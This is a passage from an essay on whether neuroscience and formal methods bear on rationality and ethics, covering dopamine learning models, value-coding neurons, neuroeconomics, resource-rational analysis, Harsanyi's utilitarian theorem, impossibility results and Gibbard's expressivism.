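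*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from the other side of the debate, calls that interpretation premature, because mice may treat two odours that precede the same water as similar, in which case the second odour would help preserve what they had learned about the first. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues report that mice needed about 94 pairings of a tone with sugar to learn the connection when the pairings were a minute apart, but only about 9 when they were ten minutes apart, so the total training time was about the same. ANCCR predicts this because it updates at each reward by an amount that depends on the time between rewards. A similar rule could be added to temporal difference learning, but Burke and colleagues consider that ad hoc.

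There is also new evidence for the older theory. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard, which also worked on the odour experiment, has unpublished data suggesting that a circuit of just two types of neuron computes the error. The dispute is unresolved, and each model may be right about part of what dopamine does.

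The dispute between ANCCR and temporal difference learning matters little to the theory of rational choice. If ANCCR is correct, mice do not learn which cues lead to rewards in the way most neuroscientists had assumed. It would not follow that the mice ought to prefer one reward to another, or that their preferences ought to be complete. Temporal difference learning would also remain a good method for the tasks it suits. Mathematicians have proved that its predictions converge on the true values under certain conditions, and those proofs do not depend on how dopamine works.

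### Neurons that track value

Other research bears more directly on utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open whether anything in a person's brain corresponds to their utilities. In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported finding something in monkeys' brains that corresponds to the monkeys' utilities.

Researchers offered monkeys two kinds of juice in varying amounts and recorded from more than 900 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. From the monkeys' choices, they worked out how much of one juice each monkey would exchange for the other. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, some neurons fired at about the same rate whichever of these it chose, and faster when it chose two drops of grape or six of apple. The firing of other neurons varied with the value of only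 one of the two offers, or with which juice the monkey chose. The firing did not depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes. Schultz (2015) says that one reason to work with monkeys is that experiments can separate reward from sights and movements in this way.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding that neurons in a monkey's brain track value is a problem for anyone who thinks that utility is only a convenient fiction, but it is less useful as a guide to what the monkey should choose. They could tell that the neurons tracked value only because they had first measured value from the monkey's choices. If a neuron had fired most for the juice the monkey kept rejecting, they would have concluded that the neuron was tracking something other than value, not that the monkey was choosing the wrong juice.

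Schultz's group has also used the founders' methods on monkeys. In 2014, William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz found the sure amount of juice that a monkey valued as much as an even gamble between a larger and a smaller amount, much as one finds the cellist's point of indifference. They repeated this to draw a utility curve for juice. Dopamine cells responded most strongly to unexpected juice where the curve was steepest, that is, where a little more juice added most to the monkey's utility.

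Later experiments tested the axioms themselves. Monkeys do not choose the same way every time, so the researchers counted an option as preferred if a monkey picked it more than half the time. By that standard, the four monkeys in a study by Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2021) satisfied continuity. Ferrari-Toniolo, Leo Chi U Seak and Schultz (2022) then tested independence on three monkeys, using gambles with the same structure as Allais's. The preference reversed in only 8 per cent of the tests, but its strength changed in 46 per cent. For example, a monkey might pick one gamble 80 per cent of the time in the first pair and the matching gamble only 60 per cent in the second. The best explanation was that the monkeys gave some probabilities too much or too little weight.

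These experiments avoid some weaknesses of the ones on people. The monkeys drank what they won and chose thousands of times, so the results can't be due to unfamiliar, imaginary fortunes. They suggest that the tendency to violate independence does not depend on language or on thinking about money. But they don't support Allais's claim that a prudent person would still violate independence after thinking it over, because researchers can't take a monkey through Savage's ticket table and ask whether it would change its choice.

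### How a third option can change a choice

Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher (2013) argued that one kind of irrational choice results from how neurons represent value. In many parts of the brain, a neuron's response to one thing falls when there are other things for nearby neurons to respond to. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation. Applied to choice, a simple version of the formula is

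firing for option i = K × Vᵢ / (σ + sum of the values of all the options),

where K sets the maximum firing rate and σ is a constant.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone and a bag of crisps is worth 8, with K at 100 and σ at 2. The firing rates are 50 for the chocolate and 40 for the crisps. Adding a biscuit worth 5 lowers these rates to 40 and 32, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. Firing is noisy, and if random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of 10, the crisps will have the higher rate 16 per cent of the time without the biscuit and 21 per cent with it. The biscuit therefore sometimes makes the person prefer the crisps to the chocolate, even though they are no hungrier for crisps than before and don't want the biscuit.

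Louie and colleagues looked for this effect in monkeys and in people. The human subjects first bid on snacks, to show how much they valued each one, and then chose from sets of three. The more valuable the worst snack in the set, the less reliably they picked the better of the other two. However, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the human result in two experiments published in 2020. Louie, Glimcher and Ryan Webb disputed the Gluth group's conclusion, so the effect on people's choices is uncertain.

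The theory of choice already implied that a biscuit nobody wants should not affect a choice between chocolate and crisps, so if the effect is real, neuroscience was not needed to show that it is irrational. Normalisation may give us a reason to excuse it. A neuron can fire only so fast. If it used one fixed scale for everything from biscuits to houses, it would fire at almost the same rate for the chocolate and the crisps. Rescaling to the options on offer makes small differences easier to detect, but causes an occasional mistake when the options change. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the limits of the neuron. Arguing from those limits is a more promising way to get from facts about the brain to norms of choice than relying on what the recordings show directly.

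### The case for mindless economics

Economists have had much the same argument about their own subject. In *Neuroeconomics: Why Economics Needs Brains* (2004), Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed replacing economists' simple model of a person with an account of what goes on inside the person. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economic models are only about choices, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. On their view, an economist who writes that a shopper maximises utility means only that the shopper's choices fit a certain pattern.

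Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replied that part of this is just a definition of economics, which one cannot argue with. He took more seriously their claim that economists can describe any psychological finding in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. He agreed that they often can, but thought the descriptions would sometimes be clumsy, and that brain data could also help economists choose between theories.

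Camerer's example is aversion to ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. This violates Savage's postulates, because no probability of drawing red from the second urn could justify avoiding it for both colours. Camerer counts about a dozen theories that explain the pattern. He thinks that if two of them fit people's choices equally well but only one is plausible as an account of the brain, economists should take that one more seriously.

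Gul and Pesendorfer complained that nobody had measured a feature of someone's preferences with a brain scanner. Camerer pointed to a 2005 study he had co-written with Ming Hsu and others. The researchers estimated each person's aversion to ambiguity from their choices. People who were less averse had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. By extending this trend to zero activity, the researchers predicted a value of 0.85 for patients with damage to that region. The patients' choices later gave an estimate of 0.82.

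That is an impressive prediction, though it concerned only a handful of patients. But such a prediction settles little about rationality. The trend implies that damage to this part of the brain makes people less averse to ambiguity, which brings them closer to obeying Savage's postulates. Someone who accepts the study's data and the postulates might conclude that the healthy region produces a bias. Someone who accepts the same data but thinks it wise to avoid unknown odds would say that the patients have lost a useful form of caution.

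Bernheim places himself between the two camps, though he shares many of the sceptics' concerns. Suppose an economist wants to know only how a sales tax affects what people buy. The tax does this by changing what happens in their brains, but data on taxes and purchases should in principle be enough to measure the effect. Two theories of the brain that imply the same purchases are equally good for this purpose, and if they imply different purchases, the economist can test them against the purchase data.

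Camerer compared neuroeconomics to the modern theory of the firm, which looks inside companies that economists once treated as black boxes. Bernheim finds the comparison misleading because economists looked inside firms to study the deals people make there, and deals are what economists study. They could have spent a century studying physics to improve their theories of production, but they did not. He also asks where looking inside the brain would stop, since its parts have parts of their own, and he doubts that economists need to master string theory to do good economics.

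Camerer is optimistic because the data economists could in principle use are often missing in practice, and even an imperfect theory of the brain might help make up for them. His example is a new product, for which there are no past choices to study.

Most of this debate is about prediction, so it has little bearing on what people ought to choose. But the sceptics' argument has a consequence for norms that they might not welcome. If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it is hard to explain how Savage could have been wrong when he chose Gamble 4. He made one choice at lunch and a different one later, and a strict follower of Gul and Pesendorfer could only record that the pattern had changed. To call the first choice an error, a theorist has to say something about what Savage wanted or believed at the time. Evidence from inside the head is then no longer irrelevant by definition,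 even if introspection turns out to supply most of it.

### What is computed and how

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a helpful way to organise this evidence in *Vision* (1982). He thought we should understand an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves and why that is the right problem (the computational level), the steps it follows (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation level). For example, a cash register adds prices because a customer should pay the sum of what each item costs. It can do this in decimal or binary notation, and with gears or transistors.

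Expected utility theory belongs to the computational level. Temporal difference learning and ANCCR are rival algorithms, and dopamine cells are part of the implementation. The discoveries about dopamine therefore left the founders' theorems intact, just as learning that a cash register uses binary wouldn't change the total a customer should pay.

But the separation is not complete, because someone who studies the steps a system takes may find that it solves a different problem from the one people had assumed. If neurons rescale values to the options on offer, perhaps the brain's problem is to choose well with cells that have a limited firing rate, and not simply to choose the best option. A theorist still has to decide whether that is the right standard for judging the choice. Herbert Simon argued that it is, long before anyone had recorded from neurons that track value.

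### Rationality for limited agents

Simon, who had studied how officials make decisions in large organisations, complained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economists credited people with impossible powers of calculation. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he later called satisficing. A person selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out the probability of every possible later offer.

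Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned a similar idea into a formal standard in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They assess the procedure a person uses to decide, instead of assessing each choice. In simplified form, the best procedure h*, out of the set H of procedures that the person's brain can carry out, is

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h],

where E stands for the expected value, u is the person's utility function, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that the procedure uses up.

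Suppose a woman is choosing between two phone contracts and values her time at 20 cents a minute. A quick look takes one minute and gives her an 80 per cent chance of picking the better contract. A full comparison takes 40 minutes and raises that chance to 99 per cent.

| | Better contract saves $30 | Better contract saves $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look | $24.00 − $0.20 = $23.80 | $240.00 − $0.20 = $239.80 |
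| Full comparison | $29.70 − $8.00 = $21.70 | $297.00 − $8.00 = $289.00 |

When $30 is at stake, she should take the quick look, even though it will lead her to the worse contract one time in five. On this view she makes no mistake on those occasions, because any procedure that avoided them would have cost her more than it saved. The same reasoning could excuse some violations of the axioms. A quick rule of thumb may occasionally produce circular preferences, and finding and removing them may not be worth the effort.

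Lieder and Griffiths can answer the objection that working out which procedure is best would itself take time and effort. She doesn't have to work it out, since evolution or experience may have given her a good procedure. The formula is a standard for judging that procedure, just as the cellist could maximise expected utility without doing any arithmetic.

This is the best case for thinking that facts about the brain matter to rationality. Savage's postulates apply in the same way to everyone, but the best procedure depends on which procedures are in H and the resources they use, and both depend on the brain. Two people with the same beliefs and desires but different brains might therefore rationally decide in different ways. Stating the formula requires no knowledge of brains, but using it to advise anybody does.

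It doesn't follow that the advice needs neuroscience. The idea behind it did not come from brain research. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested decades earlier that a rational person should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of working it out. Researchers can also often measure time, mistakes and effort without studying the brain. They can time people making a comparison and count how often they get it wrong. To measure effort, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues (2013) gave people memory tasks of varying difficulty and asked how much less money they would accept to do an easy one instead of a hard one.

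Such measures have a weakness, because they show how much people dislike effort, not what it costs them. If a man gives up on his tax return after ten minutes, a theorist can always defend his choice as rational by saying that thinking must be very costly for him. Almost any behaviour would count as rational if costs were chosen this way. To prevent this, the theorist needs evidence about cost that does not come from the behaviour it is supposed to justify.

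Brain research might supply it, although energy use, the most obvious candidate, has not worked well. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but hard thinking raises its consumption by only a few per cent, which seems too little to explain why people find it so unpleasant. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that mental tiredness comes from a build-up of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another. After a day of demanding mental work, their subjects had more glutamate in a part of the prefrontal cortex than people who had done easier work. They also became more inclined to choose rewards that came sooner or took less effort. If glutamate has to be cleared away before that region can work properly again, the man with the tax return may have good reason to stop when he feels tired. If the feeling comes long before any such build-up,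 he might do better to ignore it and carry on.

The answer would change what the formula implies is rational for him to do, but it would not show that the formula is the right standard. A follower of Savage could still say that the man's preferences ought to be consistent and that his brain merely makes consistency difficult.

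## Have formal methods had comparable success with morality?

Morality may have had a success like those of von Neumann and Savage, though Dai granted in his 2011 comment that it has had none. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied their axioms to how to weigh one person's good against another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call his result a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. They say ethicists have largely neglected it, probably because the usual presentations involve difficult mathematics.

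Harsanyi wanted to fill a gap in utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and the harm that an act does to each person, but as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham gave no reason for adding. One could instead give extra weight to gains for the worst off.

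### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries whose outcomes affect several people. It has three assumptions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the expected-utility axioms.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall, as an impartial observer would judge them, obeys the same axioms.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

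Harsanyi showed that the overall utility of an outcome is then a weighted sum of its utilities for each person:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

If we also assume that whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, all the weights are positive. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences, and *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome 1987) reinterprets the theorem as one about what is good for people.

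Suppose an aunt is choosing birthday presents for twins, Ann and Bob. A bicycle would be best for either of them. For Ann, a book is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a bicycle, and for Bob, a football is exactly as good as a 0.3 chance. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting a bicycle has a utility of 1, the book is worth 0.6 to Ann and the football 0.3 to Bob. We can set overall utility at 0 if neither twin gets anything and at 1 if both get bicycles. The aunt is impartial, and thinks that a bicycle for just one twin has an overall utility of 0.5, whichever twin gets it. How good would it be to give Ann the book and Bob the football?

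If Bob gets nothing either way, the options differ only in how good they are for Ann. A book for Ann alone is therefore as good overall as a 0.6 chance of a bicycle for Ann alone, which comes to 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. In the same way, a football for Bob alone comes to 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. We can now compare two ways of using a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Presents together | Ann gets the book, Bob the football | Neither gets anything |
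| Presents separately | Only Ann gets a present, the book | Only Bob gets a present, the football |

Either way, Ann has a half chance of the book and Bob a half chance of the football. The two lotteries are equally good for each twin, so they are equally good overall. If x is the overall utility of giving both presents, then

0.5x = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.15,

so x is 0.45, which is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, the weighted sum of the twins' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem in roughly this way. Nobody assumed that the aunt should add. The addition comes from the rule for averaging over chances, once a coin toss has linked presents given together to presents given separately.

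If the aunt can afford either a bicycle or both the book and the football, she should buy the bicycle, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. Bob then gets nothing. She can't count this inequality against buying the bicycle unless she gives up one of the assumptions.

### Fairness

Suppose she has bought one bicycle. She could give it to Ann, for an overall utility of 0.5, or toss a coin for it, for an expected overall utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing the coin was better because it gave both people a fair chance. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) gives a case with higher stakes, in which two patients need the same kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long.

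Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject the independence axiom for the overall ranking, though not for each person's own good. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what could replace it. They assumed that if two options are equally good overall but some people do better under one and some under the other, tossing a coin between them is better than either. They also assumed that a one-in-three chance of one such option and a two-in-three chance of the other is as good as the reverse. With these axioms, overall good is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is

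W = A + B + AB,

where A and B are the expected utilities of Ann and Bob. Giving Ann the bicycle scores 1 + 0 + 0, or 1, while tossing the coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.25.

This gives the answer Diamond wanted, but it has the odd consequence that the aunt should go on tossing the coin for ever. If Ann wins the toss, handing over the bicycle now scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25, so the aunt should toss again, and so on. She can avoid this by counting the toss she has already made, but then her choice depends on more than the options still ahead, which Gustafsson objected to in the botanist's case. Harsanyi also thought that a taste for artificial lotteries would lead to highly counterintuitive policies.

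Broome kept the axioms and redescribed the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes, and if the second includes an unfairness to Bob, it is worse. The draw is then better whoever wins, so preferring it is consistent with the axioms. In *John Broome* (2021), an interview by Bradley and Fleurbaey, he says that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion, and that this explains why lotteries are fair. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving them equal chances is the closest anyone can come to satisfying both claims equally.

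Bradley and Stefánsson think this reply is partly right but leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. Allais's prudent person could say that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is a different outcome from simply winning nothing, and would then no longer violate Savage's postulates. But if every difference can count, the axioms rule out almost nothing. A theorist therefore has to judge which differences matter before applying the axioms, and the theorem doesn't help with that judgment.

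### What do the utilities measure?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities, like the cellist's 0.7, come from comparisons between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being, which may be a different quantity. John Weymark, who later formalised the objection, describes it in his encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (2013) as the claim that these utilities are not a suitable measure for comparing welfare.

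Suppose, for example, that we can measure well-being, and that everybody's utility is the square root of it.

| | Sum of well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has 100, Bob has 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Ann and Bob have 36 each | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Utilitarians prefer the unequal outcome, which has more well-being. But Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, favours the equal one. The theorem is therefore compatible with prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

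The same square root also determines which risks are worth taking for one person. An even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 5 for Ann, and a certain 36 has a utility of 6, so the certain 36 is better for her. Given Harsanyi's assumptions and equal concern for everyone, people who think that risk worth avoiding for Ann's sake should also think the inequality between Ann and Bob worth avoiding. Broome emphasizes this link in *General and Personal Good*. The link seems to be a discovery, since few people would have guessed that their views about risks to one person committed them to a view about equality.

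Harsanyi never really answered Sen. He complained that Sen wanted to rank policies by these utilities but refused to call them welfare, which he considered camouflage. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she doubts that the point had much substance. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but they may have had no definite idea of what made one improvement twice as large as another. Similarly, if someone has only ever compared parcels by which doors they fit through, it isn't clear whether "twice as big" means twice the width or twice the volume. Broome had suggested using expected-utility theory to define amounts of well-being. On Greaves's view, Harsanyi could use this definition to make "well-being" more precise, and utilitarianism would then be true if his other assumptions were.

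The new definition preserves the name "utilitarianism", but the aunt still has to decide how much risk is worth taking for Ann's sake, and the definition does not affect the answer.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other ways to measure well-being, and one of them would make brain research useful. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, might identify pleasure with a hormone level or the firing rate of certain neurons, which already has a scale. But this would imply that the same change in firing always has the same value, whatever the person's circumstances. The hedonist would need a reason to choose this scale over the others, and could not get that reason from brain recordings.

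We still need a way to compare one person's utilities with another's, a problem that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open. The aunt chose to weight Ann and Bob equally, but the theorem would also have allowed her to count Ann ten times as much as Bob. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagined having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He thought that the same psychological laws determine how much utility anyone with certain traits gets from a certain situation, and that we rely on a rough estimate of those laws when we compare two friends. He admitted that people know very little about these laws and often make mistakes, but he denied that this made the comparisons meaningless.

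Applying Harsanyi's theorem requires psychology, although proving it does not. Brain research might eventually improve the estimates of people's benefits, and so might knowing the people better. Broome holds the more radical view that ethical judgements about whose benefit counts for more help to determine how large the benefits are. The philosopher Jake Nebel disagrees, and prefers to think that benefits can be compared independently of such judgements. If Broome is right, it is harder to use the theorem as an argument for adding up benefits, because people choose the measure partly so that adding gives the right answer.

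### Proofs that principles conflict

Other theorems show that principles which look attractive separately cannot all be true. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known one in 1951. Suppose three residents of a small town rank three projects.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Library | Park | Pool |
| Resident 2 | Park | Pool | Library |
| Resident 3 | Pool | Library | Park |

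Two of the three residents prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but majority voting produces circular preferences, like the collector's preferences among paintings.

Arrow asked whether some other rule would do better. He wanted it to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He also required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Finally, there should be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions. His result doesn't rule out Harsanyi's sum because the sum depends on how large each person's gains and losses are, while Arrow's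 rules use only the order of each person's preferences.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, has its own impossibility theorems. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the underlying problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a version of it to prove an impossibility theorem in 1989. The problem arises when we compare three possible populations, where any well-being above zero makes a life worth living.

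| | People | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 999 million at 1 | 1,099 million |
| Z | 1,000 million at 2 | 2,000 million |

Population A is a million people with excellent lives. A+ contains the same people, just as well off, and many extra people with lives worth living. It seems that adding them cannot make things worse, so A+ is at least as good as A. Z has the same number of people as A+, more total well-being, and perfect equality, but everyone's life is barely worth living. Z seems better than A+, so by transitivity it is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to give up one of the principles that led to it. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar results from weaker principles, which makes it harder to avoid such conclusions by slightly adjusting one principle.

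These successes did not require studying the brain, but they have not led to the kind of agreement that Savage's theory enjoys among economists. Different philosophers have defended accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, denying that adding the extra people is harmless, and giving up transitivity. As with Newcomb's problem, the proofs show what we must give up to accept each answer, but people disagree about what to give up.

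### From normative ethics to metaethics

All of these theorems belong to normative ethics, and a proof that some principles conflict does not explain what would make any of them true. Someone who believes in moral facts can treat Harsanyi's weighted sum as a truth about goodness, while an error theorist can accept the same proof and still hold that nothing is really good. Weymark reports that Harsanyi thought moral rules have the form "if you want A, do B", but Harsanyi argued for this separately from his theorem.

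Still, a theorem can sometimes count against a metaethical view. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, argues that many such views have consequences for what is right or good, because anyone who says what "wrong" applies to also says which acts are wrong. Suppose "better for the town" just means "preferred by most of its residents", and the town has three residents. One ranks the library first, the park second and the pool third. Another ranks the park first, then the pool, then the library, and the third ranks the pool first, then the library, then the park. By the definition, the library is better than the park, the park is better than the pool, and the pool is better than the library. If "better than" cannot form a cycle, the definition is wrong. Hypothetical rankings are enough to show this, though they do not show which definition is right.

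Schroeder thinks that traditional noncognitivism avoids such commitments. Noncognitivists explain moral words by what people use them to do, such as praise or condemn, so their theory does not imply that any particular act is wrong. But if "wrong" only expresses condemnation, it is hard to explain why some moral arguments are valid. A speaker can accept the sentence "If it is wrong to sell the dog, it is wrong to get Tom to sell it" without condemning the sale. Yet if she then decides that selling the dog is wrong, it follows that getting Tom to sell it is wrong too.

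### Judgements as plans

The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered this problem with tools much like those of decision theory. He is an expressivist, who holds that moral and other normative judgements express states of mind, such as plans, rather than describing facts. For Gibbard, to think that someone ought to leave is roughly to plan to leave if in that person's situation. Lenman explains in a review of *Reconciling Our Aims* that Gibbard treats moral questions as planning questions about when to feel sentiments such as guilt and resentment.

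In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard imagined people with complete plans, which cover every situation they could possibly be in. A judgement rules out some pairings of a way the world might be with a complete plan. In the umbrella example, with only two kinds of weather, there are four complete plans.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | Possible | Ruled out |
| Take it only in the rain | Possible | Ruled out |
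| Take it only when dry | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Never take it | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The judgement "it is raining" rules out everything in the dry column. "One ought to take an umbrella when it rains" rules out the two bottom rows. In both remaining combinations, the plan for the present weather is to take the umbrella, so "one ought to take an umbrella now" follows. Gibbard could explain the sentence about the dog in the same way, since that sentence rules out every plan that avoids selling the dog but allows getting Tom to sell it.

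Gibbard's complete plans resemble Savage's acts, except that they assign an action to each situation instead of a consequence to each state. He needed the plans only to explain meaning and did not expect people to make them. Gibbard (2008) later drew on Harsanyi as well in *Reconciling our aims*, which defends a broadly utilitarian ethics for people who have to plan how to live together and has an appendix called "The Harsanyi-like Result".

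So formal methods have contributed to metaethics by weakening a serious objection to expressivism. They have not shown that expressivism is true, because someone who believes in moral facts could use the same table and add that one of the plans is objectively correct. Critics also complain that Gibbard assumes what he needed to explain. Two beliefs conflict when they cannot both be true, but if plans are neither true nor false, he needs another account of why a plan to leave and a plan to stay are inconsistent. He took disagreement with a plan as basic, and it is not obvious that he was entitled to.

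### The right prior

Gibbard gave the same kind of account of rationality as of morality. Dai was not an expressivist, but in the 2011 discussions he similarly suggested that moral words might refer to a single concept of normativity, which also appears in questions such as "What is the correct decision theory?" and "What is the right prior?" A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with before seeing any evidence. Dai thought there might instead be several distinct but related kinds of normativity, and he wanted to keep the possibilities open until people better understood what "right" meant in these questions.

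Premise 3, that the approach which worked for rationality will probably suit morality, is more plausible if Dai's suggestion is correct. But if "right" in "the right prior" has no more to do with morality than it does in "the right screwdriver", progress with priors gives little reason for optimism about ethics.

Muehlhauser was fairly sceptical that humans share a concept of morality or of normativity, and promised to explain why with evidence from psychology and neuroscience on how people represent concepts. He also thought that thirty years of such research made Sawin's suggestion of a mental module for "ought" implausible. Another reader doubted that this mattered. He thinks of gold as the element with atomic number 79, and his aunt thinks of it as the shiny, heavy, valuable stuff in jewellery, but both are talking about gold. In the same way, people whose brains represent "ought" differently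 could still be disagreeing about one subject. The comparison works only if "ought" refers to something, as "gold" refers to the metal, and whether it does is one of the main questions of metaethics.

Even a shared concept would not guarantee a shared method. "True" presumably means the same in geometry as in astronomy, but astronomy requires observation in a way that geometry does not.

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo used the resemblance between morality and rational belief to argue that there are moral facts. Error theorists usually object that moral facts would be strange, because they would give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted. Cuneo replied that facts about what it is reasonable to believe are strange in the same way. If the evidence shows that a man's business is failing, he has reason to believe it, however much he would prefer not to. Cuneo concluded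 that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about reasonable belief either, and since there are facts about reasonable belief, there are also moral facts. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends morality by pointing to something equally suspect that nobody wants to give up. An error theorist who denied that there are facts about reasonable belief would have to admit that nobody has any reason to believe the error theory.

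Some error theorists accept this. Jonas Olson has argued that their view could still be true and their arguments sound even if nobody had a reason, in Cuneo's sense, to believe it, which is a consistent but uncomfortable position. Chris Heathwood replied that the two kinds of fact are less alike than Cuneo thinks. On his view, to call a belief reasonable is just to say that it is probably true given the evidence. This is an ordinary fact about probability, perhaps no stranger than a fair coin's even chance of landing heads, whereas moral facts would still be strange.

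Heathwood's reply depends on what "probably true given the evidence" means. Suppose a medical test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a patient is ill. After a positive result, a doctor who began by thinking the disease 50 per cent likely should now think it 90 per cent likely. A doctor who began at 1 per cent should think it only about 8 per cent likely. Both can satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Records of past patients may show which doctor had the better starting probability, or prior, but no such records exist for questions like how simple the laws of nature are. To say what is probable there, Heathwood needs to say which prior is right. If he means only that some priors have led to accurate predictions, he has to explain why past accuracy is evidence about the future, which a person with a sufficiently odd prior would deny. If he means that people ought to start from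 a certain prior whatever they want, he is relying on the kind of fact he was trying to avoid.

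## What can brain research tell us about the nature of moral judgement?

Cuneo and Heathwood disagree about whether moral facts would be any stranger than facts about reasonable belief, and brain scans seem unlikely to settle their disagreement. But metaethics also includes questions about human psychology. One is whether a woman who says that her brother was wrong to keep a lost wallet is stating a belief or expressing anger. Another is whether she could sincerely think it wrong to keep lost wallets and yet have no inclination to return one herself. Philosophers have tried to answer such questions with evidence from brain-damaged patients, psychopaths and brain scans.

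### Which questions are about minds?

Richard Joyce worked out where such evidence could help in *What neuroscience can (and cannot) contribute to metaethics*, a chapter in a 2008 collection. He is an error theorist, so he was not trying to defend the existence of moral facts. Katz (2008) remarks in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience* that Joyce defended ethics against piecemeal attacks from neuroscience while suggesting that it would collapse as a whole for other reasons.

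Joyce first considered emotivism, roughly the view that people who make moral judgements in public are expressing emotions rather than beliefs. Someone might try to support it with brain scans showing activity in regions involved in emotion while people think about moral matters. According to Christian Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, Joyce replied that this would show at most that emotions cause or accompany moral judgements, not that the judgements express them. A tenant may ring his landlord because he is furious that the boiler has broken again, but the sentence "the boiler has broken again" reports the fault and doesn't express his fury. Conversely, "I'm sorry" expresses regret even when the speaker feels none. Joyce thought researchers should study the conventions of moral language, not the brain, to find out which of these sentences "that was wrong" resembles.

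The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes the claim that moral sentences do not state anything that could be true or false in a robust sense from the claim that the states of mind behind those sentences are not beliefs. Brain research bears more directly on the second claim, but even there we need an account of what makes a state of mind a belief.

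Joyce also distinguished three views called moral rationalism. Psychological rationalists think that moral decisions come from a faculty of reason. Conceptual rationalists think that the concept of a moral requirement implies that it is also a requirement of practical rationality. Justificatory rationalists think that people who do wrong are acting irrationally, whether or not the concept implies it.

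Neuroscience could undermine the strong form of psychological rationalism, which holds that reason alone is enough to produce moral judgements. If people with intact reasoning but damaged emotions could not make moral judgements, that would be evidence against this view. A weaker form, which holds that reason is necessary but not sufficient, is compatible with any amount of emotional activity. Justificatory rationalism does not depend on what causes a judgement. If it is irrational for the brother to keep the wallet, it is irrational whether his sister condemned him out of anger or after an hour's thought. Joyce allowed one exception: neuroscience might show that people do not meet even the minimum conditions for being rational agents.

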